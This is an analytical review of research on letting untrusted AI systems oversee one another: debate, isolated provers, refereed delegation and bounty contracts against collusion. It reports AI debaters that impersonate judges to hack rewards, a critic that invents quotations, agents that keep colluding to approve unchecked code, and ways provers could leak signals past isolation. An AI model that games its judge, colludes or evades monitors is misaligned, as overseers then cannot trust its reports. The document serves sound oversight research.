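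| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation makes sense. A critic that is no better than the judge at this has little to add, and a judge that doesn't check the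 criticism is still relying on an untrusted source.

Where debate helped, it mostly made the judge less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable improvement for safety plans, and also for training if the verdicts serve as rewards, since approving wrong answers teaches the system to produce more of them.

Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is surprising because in theory the power of debate comes from a long exchange. Perhaps the problems were short enough for the critic to find the error immediately.

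### Training debaters to win

Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters. Training is the more severe test, because a system rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking, instead of learning what is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the training rewards.

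A single model learned to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. In the comparison runs, there was no Bob, and the judge saw only Alice's solution.

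Alice, when trained alone, soon learned to cheat. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, while without him it peaked at 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two extra points, and they seem right for Drexler's question, because someone who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when a system has passed its peak and can't stop the training there.

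The good result depended on limiting the length of critiques, though. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he won on almost all problems because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers then penalized critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless something restrains the players. But a word limit makes complicated flaws harder to explain. A critic can probably report a gap in a monitoring program in 150 words, but may need far more to explain what is wrong with a theory of an agent's motives.

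When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob started bluffing. He made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When the researchers let Alice reply, her accuracy rose almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. So rebuttals can help, at least when a judge is too weak to check a critique by itself.

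### People as judges, and the size of the gap

AI judges are cheap enough to use throughout training, but in Drexler's scenario people must ultimately decide what to believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. The researchers designed the human experiments, which had 507 participants in total, so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

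Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a modest improvement in absolute terms because a coin flip would have been right half the time. Hearing one expert argue for one side barely changed accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Pooling several people's independent verdicts, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate together added nothing.

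Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title perhaps overstates the contrast, because several models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed half the AI judges to hold false beliefs, so that they too started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing.

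The AI judges in the programming and puzzle experiment may have done better because they could test objections. A judge can work through a counterexample to a piece of code, but to decide whether an airliner was in regular service in 2000, it has to rely on what it has already learned or what it is told. Questions about AI agency include both claims a judge can test and claims it has to take on trust.

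Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges confer after the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%). Diversity, which Drexler wanted among the players, seems to help among the judges too.

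In most of these experiments the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. In debates over a small set of factual questions, models with greater general capability were better judges but not noticeably better debaters. This is encouraging because skill at persuasion didn't grow faster than skill at judging in these debates.

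The researchers then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain where each system oversees a slightly stronger one. In their numerical examples for four kinds of oversight game, debate did best, but the chance of success was below 52% in all four when the final system stood 400 points above the first overseer, and lower still for bigger gaps. These figures extrapolate from 2025 models and are weak evidence about any particular superintelligent system, but they give no reason to hope that the gap won't matter.

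### When opponents teach each other badly

The complexity theorem describes debaters who already play perfectly, but not how they would learn to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that opposition can hinder this learning.

In one example, the debaters face the same question repeatedly. The first debater proposes an answer and one of two arguments. If the argument is the decisive one, the judge rules correctly whatever the second debater says; otherwise the verdict follows the second debater's reply. Neither debater knows at first which argument is decisive. The first debater has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the second debater then happens to echo the wrong answer, the judge accepts it, and the first debater, who is winning, never has a reason to change. On average, the pair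 is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, however long they play.

An opponent that always contradicts would have exposed the error. But a debater that judges its strategy only by the worst case has no reason to prefer contradiction, because in that case it faces a decisive argument every time and loses whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a debater only for losses it could have avoided. In the first example, this lowers the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5. In a second example, however, opponents penalized this way can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters that cooperate to find out what the judge considers true make at most one mistake.

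The cooperating debaters in the theorem share the goal of getting the answer right. Nobody can assume that in Drexler's scenario, so the theorem doesn't justify letting untrusted systems cooperate. The first example is more relevant, because it shows that an opponent can let a false answer stand without colluding. To the judge, an opponent with no incentive to look for errors could look the same as one that hides them on purpose.

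In ordinary learning from labeled examples, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good method eventually makes mistakes at close to that rate. Lechner and colleagues show that wrong verdicts can do much more damage in learning from debate, where each one can cause several mistakes, and more when the problem is harder to learn. This weakens any plan to make up for an unreliable judge by holding more debates.

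### What zero-sum rewards can prevent

If Bob keeps quiet about a flaw in Alice's plan, he loses the debate, and because the rewards are zero-sum, Alice can't compensate him within the game without giving up as much as he gains. Repeating the debate doesn't change this. Threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because both suspects gain from cooperating, but debaters have no such joint gain. Irving and colleagues also warn against relaxing the zero-sum rule by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

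This protection covers only incentives within the game. With the earlier rewards of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, Bob prefers to lose on purpose if he and Alice share an outside stake *g* greater than 2 in her flawed plan.

With an outside stake, repetition starts to matter again, because the debaters can take turns losing. Let *d* be the chance of another debate, and suppose that both go back to honest debating, with even chances of winning, once either of them breaks the arrangement. If Bob goes along, the stakes are worth *g* / (1 − *d*) to him in total, and his alternating losses and wins add up to −1 / (1 + *d*). If he exposes the flaw, he gets 1 now and nothing on average afterward. Going along is at least as good when

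*g* / (1 − *d*) − 1 / (1 + *d*) ≥ 1.

For a single debate (*d* = 0), this gives the threshold of 2 again. If each debate has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a stake of about 0.15 is enough. Players that can predict each other's decisions might not need the threat of retaliation.

Using one model for both sides makes the problem worse. Researchers like to do this because it keeps the debaters evenly matched, as with the DeepMind model that played both Alice and Bob. Training rewards each role separately, so it still trains them to oppose each other. But the two rewards always add up to the same total. A model that came to care about that total would be indifferent to who won, and any stake outside the debate, however small, would decide what it did.

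Players might also attack the game itself. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. They point out that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt. It could, but winning one debate is a much smaller reward than winning all of them. The judge also can't question the debaters separately and compare their stories, as a judge could with isolated players, because each debater hears everything the other says.

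Some runs of the DeepMind experiments came close to testing debaters who share an outside aim. In these runs, which used the weakened judge, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Bob therefore had to defend Alice's wrong answers, even though this worked against his own interest in winning. Training overrode much of this. Alice went back to solving the problems, and her accuracy peaked at roughly the level it reached without the instructions, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge did worse. Kenton and colleagues call such instructions a relatively mild stress test. The players had been told to want the wrong verdict but gained nothing from it, so they lost nothing by giving up the aim. A system that really wanted a flawed safety plan to succeed might behave well throughout training and wait for a debate about that plan.

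## Cross-examining provers that cannot talk to each other

Zero-sum rewards stop working when both debaters want the same false answer to win. The theory of multi-prover interactive proofs assumes that all the players want the judge to believe the same claim, whether or not it is true. The judge questions them separately rather than using rewards to change what they want. The theory's theorems are the strongest mathematical support for Drexler's hope.

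In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge of a claim by answering the judge's questions. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) added a second prover. The two provers can plan a joint strategy for as long as they like, but once the questioning starts, they can't communicate or hear each other's questions. The paper compares them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms. The interrogator picks questions at random, so the suspects can't predict them.

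### The map-coloring game

Suppose two provers claim that a map with 100 borders can be painted in three colors so that neighboring countries always differ. In each round, the judge picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colors of the two countries on either side. The judge then picks one of those two countries at random and asks the second prover for that country's color. The provers pass the round if the first prover's two colors differ and the second prover's answer matches the first's.

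If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a valid coloring beforehand and pass every round.

Suppose the map includes Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Each of these borders the other three, so the claim is false. The second prover hears only one country's name each round, so its strategy for a round amounts to a coloring of the whole map, which must break the rule somewhere. Say it colors both Belgium and Luxembourg red. The judge picks their border with probability 1/100. The first prover then has to name two different colors, so at least one of them contradicts the second prover's coloring, and the judge asks the second prover about that country with probability at least 1/2. Each round therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/200. The provers' chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most (199/200)^1000, or about 0.7%.

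Switching to a new coloring every round doesn't help the provers, because every coloring has a bad border. But the judge has to ask the questions one round at a time. A prover that received all 1,000 questions at once could make each answer depend on the whole list, and then the judge couldn't simply multiply the probabilities.

This calculation doesn't depend on the provers' goals, so it holds even if they have an enormous outside stake in the lie. It also holds if they are copies of one system or know each other's programs completely, because a prover that can predict its partner's answer to every question still doesn't know which question the partner received. Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that using more than two provers doesn't increase what the judge can verify. In Drexler's list, a large number of players helps because one of them might defect, but here the judge doesn't rely on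 anyone defecting.

The guarantee depends on the judge's random choices being unpredictable and on the provers being isolated. A prover that could predict those choices would know what its partner was about to be asked. Even a very small leak between the provers can also ruin the guarantee. If the border between Belgium and Luxembourg is the only bad one in the agreed coloring, the first prover needs just one bit to tell the second whether the judge asked about that border. The second prover then changes Luxembourg to green when necessary, and the pair passes every round. If the judge questions the second prover only after the first has answered, the first could send the bit simply by delaying its answer.

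Distance could in principle keep the provers from communicating, because no message travels faster than light. Two provers 3,000 kilometers apart can't consult each other if both must answer within ten milliseconds. But a system that needs five seconds to think would have to be 1.5 million kilometers from its partner, about four times the distance to the Moon. In practice, people would have to rely on sealed hardware and on whoever builds and runs it.

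### What isolation adds

With only 100 borders, the judge could ask for the whole coloring and check it. Separate questioning becomes valuable when the solution is too long to read. A short program can describe a map with 2^300 countries by calculating whether two given countries share a border. The class NEXP consists of problems like this one, where a solution may be exponentially long compared with the question and take exponential time to check. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in NEXP and have only a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one.

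The coloring game is too weak for this, because the judge would almost never pick the one bad border among so many. In the 1991 proof, the provers instead answer questions about polynomials that encode the solution. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a small lie changes the correct answers to almost all the questions. A manageable number of random questions is therefore enough to expose the lie.

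A single prover can adapt its later answers to the judge's earlier questions. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, treats isolated provers more like a reference book finished before the questioning began. The judge can look up any entry without changing the others. If the provers can talk, they amount to a single prover, and the judge can verify only claims in PSPACE, the class that debate also reaches. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much smaller than NEXP, although nobody has proved it.

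Two provers that cannot communicate could still coordinate by sharing entangled quantum particles, whose measurements are correlated in ways that no prior agreement can reproduce. This could undermine a protocol designed for provers without entanglement. But Ito and Vidick (2012) showed in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* that a suitable protocol still works for every problem in NEXP.

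Ben-Or and colleagues were mainly interested in cryptography, which usually relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, though a superintelligent system might. In their method for sealing a secret bit, one prover commits to the bit and the other reveals it later. To reveal a different bit, the second prover would have to guess a coin toss that the judge has shown only to the first. However intelligent it is, its chance of success is at most 1/2, and *n* repetitions reduce that to 1/2^*n*.

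Isolation can also help in a debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debaters often used vague terms and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers responded by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent taken just after it made a claim, so that the copy didn't know what the opponent said later. The human experiments approximated this with teams of two, but an AI system can be copied exactly. A liar then has to settle every detail in advance or risk having its copies contradict each other, and settling the details gives the honest debater a definite claim to attack. In theory this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, and it seemed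 to help the human judges too.

Provers can't get a false claim accepted except by luck, but nothing here stops them from deliberately failing to prove a true one. So if they fail to prove that a safety plan works, people learn very little about the plan.

### One honest server

The provers in these theorems have unlimited computing power, and even honest ones may need it. But even a superintelligent system could not color 2^300 countries one by one. Refereed delegation is a related method for computations that the players can carry out. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a weak client gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed to get the correct result if at least one server is honest.

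If all the servers report the same result, the client accepts it. If two disagree, the client finds the first step where their computations diverge by repeated halving, as in the debate about counting primes. Each time, the servers send a short fingerprint of their memory instead of the whole memory. The fingerprint is calculated so that nobody knows how to find two different memories that share one. For a computation of a billion steps, about 30 halvings narrow the dispute to one step, which the client carries out itself. It then drops any server that got the step wrong and compares the remaining ones. The honest server never loses such a comparison. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers.

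The dishonest servers may communicate freely, but at least one server must be honest. As with Drexler's critics, a large group will probably include an honest server if each decides independently whether to lie. If all the servers tell the same lie, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it.

| Arrangement | What the judge relies on | May the players talk? | What the judge can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
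| **One prover** | Random questions | – | PSPACE |
| **Debate** | Opposed interests | Yes | PSPACE |
| **Two isolated provers** | Random questions and isolation | No | NEXP |
| **Refereed delegation** | One honest server | Yes | Computations the servers can run |

The fingerprints also bring back a cryptographic assumption, that no server can find two different memories with the same fingerprint. A superintelligent server might be able to find them. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a second protocol that works however much computing power the servers have. It covers a narrower range of computations, roughly those that many processors can finish quickly by working in parallel.

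People could use refereed delegation to run a huge simulated test of an AI agent on machines they don't trust. They would have to fix all the random events beforehand, so that honest servers get identical results. The method would then show that the servers ran the test as written, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

### Neural networks as provers and judges

The theorems describe ideal players who follow a protocol that mathematicians wrote. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead let neural networks learn how to question and answer. They proved that valid proof systems correspond to equilibria of a game in which the judge commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. Training may not find such an equilibrium, so they also ran experiments.

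In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether computer programs were correct, with GPT-4o as the prover. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a subtly buggy one, which differed by a median of seven characters. Provers earned a reward whenever the judge accepted a program, correct or not. In the version with two isolated provers, both therefore gained from the same false answer, which reproduces on a small scale the situation that worries people about Drexler's games.

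After eight rounds of training, the one-prover and two-prover versions each improved the judge's accuracy by about 11% compared with a judge trained alone. The second prover didn't noticeably raise the average, but it did help in the worst cases. Hammond and Adam-Day counted the programs that the judge got wrong in all ten attempts, and the two-prover version had the fewest.

Debate did less well at first. One debater always argued for rejection, and alleging one bug is easier than defending every line, so the judge learned to reject too often. The researchers then changed the training so that the judge sometimes learned from the true answer instead of its own successful guesses. This improved worst-case results for every method, especially debate. It also greatly raised the average accuracy of the judge working alone, so part of the original advantage over it probably came from the training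 method.

A simpler experiment did not support the two-prover version. The judge had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines were the same network drawn differently. It learned to recognize matching pairs almost perfectly with one prover, but it didn't improve with two. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the task has an easy solution with one prover, which is harder to learn with more provers. This seems plausible, but the result also shows that a theoretically stronger arrangement can perform worse in practice.

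A bigger gap between these results and the theorem is that the map-coloring calculation holds for every strategy the provers could choose, while a test score is an average over particular problems and provers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of guarantee for this reason. A judge that is right about 99% of test cases may be wrong about the same 1% every time, and a hostile prover that writes the safety plan can aim for those cases.

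Using language models without special training doesn't solve this problem either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) structures exchanges between such models like an interactive proof, but notes that the formal guarantees don't carry over, because the models can miss valid challenges and accept wrong arguments. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that their work doesn't guarantee safety, and that their method trains a strong system to mislead a weaker one. Their judge learned from programs already known to be correct or incorrect, but nobody has thousands of plans for controlling superintelligent agents, labeled by whether they worked.

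### Claims that a program can settle

Even with ideal players, the proofs apply only to claims with an exact mathematical statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations in which some steps are questions to a person or a database, such as whether a passage in a contract is correct. Theorists call the source of these answers an oracle, because the proof can't make use of how the answers are produced. The algebra behind the one-prover and two-prover theorems turns every step into polynomials, but human judgment has no formula to convert. Debate's PSPACE result still holds when an oracle is added, but the one-prover result doesn't. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in the paper, considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it holds with an oracle.

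No method with a single prover can handle every computation of this sort. If the result depends on each of a million human judgments, a prover can change it by misreporting one, so the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore turn to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. Suppose that fraction is 1%. A prover who wants a different result has to misreport more than 10,000 of the million judgments, and 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. The protocols also have to establish that the prover asked the right questions. Random checks would be of little use for a safety argument that a single wrong judgment can overturn.

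Some questions about AI agents have exact versions. One earlier example was whether a monitoring program contains a gap, which people could define as any input of up to 1,000 characters that makes the program approve a command on a forbidden list. The claim that no such input exists is in PSPACE, so in principle a single untrusted prover with enough computing power could prove it to a weak judge. Few questions about AI agency are in that form yet. To prove that an agent shares its operators' aims, for example, somebody would first have to define "shares" and "aims" precisely enough for a program to evaluate. The untrusted systems could offer a definition, but they might choose one that leaves out the failure they want to hide, and then correctly prove that the agent meets it.

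## Rewards for exposing a conspiracy: cloud contracts and cartel leniency

Refereed delegation fails when all the servers return the same false answer. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) try to prevent this in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* by paying one colluder to betray the other. In their scheme, a client hires two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares the results. The companies could save money by agreeing on a made-up answer instead of doing the work. Hiring a third company would make this harder, but the client would then probably pay more than it would to do the work in-house.

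### Three contracts for two servers

The contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold the parties' money and pay it out automatically, so nobody has to trust anyone else to pay. The amounts below are invented but satisfy the conditions in the proofs. The computation costs each server 6, and the client pays each server 10.

Under the first contract, the Prisoner's contract, each server also puts down a deposit of 40. If the two answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation for a fee of 25. A server that cheated loses its deposit. If the other server was honest, it receives the remaining 15 as a bonus, for a profit of 10 − 6 + 15 = 19. If both cheat with the same answer, each makes only 10. A server does better by being honest even if it expects its partner to cheat. The contract again creates a prisoner's dilemma, and it works whenever the deposit is larger than the cost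 of the work plus the third party's fee (here 6 + 25 = 31).

The servers can escape the dilemma by secretly signing a Colluder's contract. One server, the leader, offers the other, the follower, a bribe of 3 to send an agreed wrong answer. Each also puts down a second deposit of 60, which it loses to its partner if it alone breaks the agreement. Each server then does better by sending the agreed wrong answer, whatever its partner does.

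| Profits (leader, follower) | Prisoner's contract only | With the Colluder's contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Only the follower honest** | −40, 19 | 20, −41 |
| **Only the leader honest** | 19, −40 | −44, 23 |
| **Same wrong answer** | 10, 10 | 7, 13 |
| **Same wrong answer, but the follower reports** | – | −43, 22 |

The last row depends on a third contract, the Traitor's contract, which the client offers to the first server that reports a conspiracy. The follower waits until the leader has committed its money, reports to the client, and only then joins the conspiracy. It sends the agreed wrong result, so it keeps its second deposit and the bribe, but it privately gives the client the correct answer. The client calls in the third party, compensates the follower for the deposit it loses under the first contract, and adds a reward. The follower ends up with 22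 instead of 13, and the leader loses 43. A leader that foresees this never proposes the conspiracy, and both servers do the work honestly.

The servers might try to restore the conspiracy with another contract. Dong and colleagues argue that this would be pointless, because once the third party steps in, a server's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That seems right for agreements that depend only on the answers. But the servers could perhaps agree to destroy both second deposits whenever the client calls in the third party after receiving matching answers. The follower would then gain 9 by reporting but lose 60. The client could offer a bigger reward, but that would restart the contest between client and servers that the Traitor's contract was meant to end.

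Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on the Ethereum network, where each cost less than a dollar. This shows that the software works, but no cloud company faced a real temptation to cheat. They also assume in their proofs that no money comes from outside. If a rival of the client paid each server more than 9 for getting the wrong answer accepted, the follower would do better to stay silent. The suggested remedy is a larger deposit, which is reasonable when the outside payment is modest and the servers are companies with money to lose. An AI system with an outside stake in a flawed safety plan may have nothing comparable to deposit.

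### How large the bounty has to be

The same comparison applies to any conspiracy that one member can ruin. Let *B* be the bounty for a true report and *G* what each player gains if the collusion succeeds, and let a failed plot pay nothing. If a player thinks the others will all stay silent with probability *p*, silence is worth *pG* on average. The player colludes when

*p* > *B* / *G*.

If the bounty is 10 and the gain from the conspiracy is 12, a player needs to be more than 83% confident that the others will stay silent to stay silent too. If the gain is 100, 10% confidence is enough. A modest bounty therefore fails when the outside stake is large, even among players who hardly trust one another.

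If a silent player is punished by losing *F* when somebody else reports, the threshold rises to (*B* + *F*) / (*G* + *F*). With *B* at 10 and *G* at 100, a penalty of 100 raises it from 0.1 to 0.55, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to about 0.92. But no penalty raises it to 1 while the bounty is smaller than the gain, so two systems that are practically certain of each other's silence will still collude. People can rule this out only by offering a bounty larger than the gain.

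Paying only the first reporter weakens the incentive somewhat, because a player that reports may not be first. If two players are equally likely to be first and there is no penalty, the threshold falls to *B* / (2*G* − *B*), or about 0.71 for a bounty of 10 and a gain of 12.

### What leniency did to cartels

Competition authorities have used this idea against human conspirators for decades. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), American policy guarantees that the first firm to confess to a cartel escapes criminal prosecution, and the EU has a similar policy. A government that grants immunity gives up only a punishment, so *B* in the formula above is close to zero and the deterrent comes almost entirely from *F*. If the cartel is worth 100 to a firm and conviction costs it 900, colluding is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 90% confident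 that its partners won't confess.

After the US Department of Justice revised its leniency program in 1993, applications surged. The surge alone does not show that there were fewer cartels, because nobody can count the ones that were never caught. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartels form and break up, and applies the model to all American indictments over a 20-year span. Better detection should at first increase the number of cartels discovered, and deterrence should later reduce it. The paper's statistical tests were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

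The evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. Brenner (2009) found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 program had made collusion harder, although his data ended soon after an important revision in 2002. In laboratory experiments, people generally form fewer cartels when leniency is available, but some studies found higher prices in the cartels that did form. Perhaps the threat of betrayal mainly discourages conspirators who don't trust each other much, and cartels whose members do trust each other survive. That would be a bad sign for Drexler's question, because the systems that most need exposing may be the ones that can predict each other best.

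Conspirators may also adapt. Marx and Zhou (2018), in *Dynamics of Mergers*, studied 28 years of European cartel decisions and found that the leniency program seems to speed up mergers between cartel members, though usually only a minority of members merge. Putting two members under one owner can remove the risk that either will betray the other. AI systems might similarly help build successors that all share one goal, which would leave no rivalry among those successors for a bounty to exploit.

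### Fines and lost rewards for AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 changed the incentives of language models that collude. Neither rewarded an agent for exposing its partner, so they test the threat of punishment rather than the bounty.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave language models control of two firms in a simulated Cournot market. Each round, a firm decides how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The firms can't exchange messages, but each can specialize in one good and leave the other to its rival, so that both face less competition. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rule, with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and with enforcement by a program that monitored the public market data. The program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in extreme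 cases suspensions.

On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.1 without a rule, 3.0 with the ban and 1.8 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44% with the ban and 6% with enforcement. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is mild evidence against Drexler's hope that diversity will disrupt collusion.

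The enforcement program aimed to make the expected penalty at least as large as the gain from collusion. If collusion brings a firm an extra 200 per round and the program detects it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 400. No firm has to confess, because the program can compare the market with the output that economic theory predicts for competing firms. A judge of safety plans has no such benchmark. The fines targeted the market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

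*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) changed the incentives only after collusion had begun. Two agents checked each other's code. They were allowed to approve work only after seeing its complete log, but the log was too long to send. Approving anyway usually earned them points, and they soon did it routinely. Cahyono saved 15 such histories per model and continued each one under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule.

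| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Agents told the reward has stopped** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Unexplained 10-point penalty** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Same penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The penalty was fairly weak, because a correct approval also earned 10 points. An agent that was sure of its partner's work would break even whether it approved or rejected. Still, most of the agents kept breaking the rule when they had nothing to gain from it. The bounty formula assumes that players work out each time what benefits them, but these agents seem to have acted partly out of habit. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories as the reward stopped, the habit disappeared in every case, which supports Drexler's proposal to start each problem afresh. Cahyono also cites work by Liu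 and colleagues (2026), in which robot-like agents colluded less when being caught meant losing an "honesty deposit", much as in the cloud contracts.

### Whether a system would believe the promise

During training, developers can make the bounty part of the reward, which shapes the system's behavior whatever it believes. But a bounty influences a system that already pursues its own goals only if the system expects people to pay. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will keep their word, a bounty of 10 is worth only 4 to it. The confidence it needs to join a conspiracy worth 12 then drops from 83% to 33%.

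Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses how developers could pay misaligned AI systems to reveal what they know, including the secret signals an AI monitor might use to collude with the system it watches. It treats credibility as the central obstacle, because an AI system cannot own property or sue anyone who breaks a promise. It therefore proposes giving the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The foundation would keep most of the money in escrow and release part of it early if people can confirm some of what the system told them.

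The system would still have to believe that the foundation exists. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out how vulnerable AI systems are to deception, since people control so much of what the systems see and remember. Drexler's precautions against collusion also make it harder to buy a confession, because a system that knows little about the world, works offline and restarts after every task has almost no way to check whether a promised payment is real, or whether anyone paid the last system that reported. Developers who deceive their systems in safety tests may also make honest offers less believable.

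One way around this is to make smaller, quicker promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that about ten cents a day might buy the cooperation of a misaligned system that is sufficiently risk-averse, and that the system could easily believe people would pay so little. But developers would first have to produce a system that risk-averse. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that it is also unclear whether models want anything at all and which entity people would be bargaining with.

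A more basic limit is that the bounty must grow with a system's chance of gaining control. Redwood Research focuses on early systems with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Even if such control were worth 10,000 to a system, a 0.1% chance of it would be worth only 10, so a bounty of 12 would be worth more. A system with a 50% chance would need more than 5,000. Redwood Research concedes that a powerful system might demand a substantial fraction of control over the future, or ignore the offer and try to take over. Drexler asked about superintelligent systems, which presumably resemble these powerful systems more than the early ones, at least if people rely on their advice.

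### Who checks the report

In the cloud contracts, the third party can settle any accusation by repeating the computation. A server that reports an invented conspiracy loses a further deposit of 25, equal to the third party's fee, and ends up with −21 instead of 4. When the judge can make mistakes, the penalty for a rejected report is harder to set. It has to be large enough to deter false reports, but it also falls on honest reporters the judge doesn't believe.

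Let *v* be the chance that the judge believes a true report and *f* the chance that the judge believes an invented one. An invented report doesn't pay, on average, if each rejected report costs the reporter at least *fB* / (1 − *f*). With exactly that penalty, a true report is worth

*B* × (*v* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If a judge believes 80% of true reports and 20% of invented ones, a bounty of 10 is worth 7.5 to an honest reporter. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the bounty is worth 2. If the systems are so persuasive that the judge believes true and invented reports equally often, the bounty is worth nothing, and increasing it doesn't help.

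Systems might also stage a conspiracy to collect the bounty. One system could put a real flaw into a safety plan so that another could report it. The cloud contracts make this unprofitable, since the leader and follower together end up with −21, compared with 8 if both are honest. With a bounty for AI systems, the exposed partner would similarly have to lose more than the reporter gains. That is difficult if the two systems care about the same things, and in particular if the exposed partner doesn't mind the punishment.

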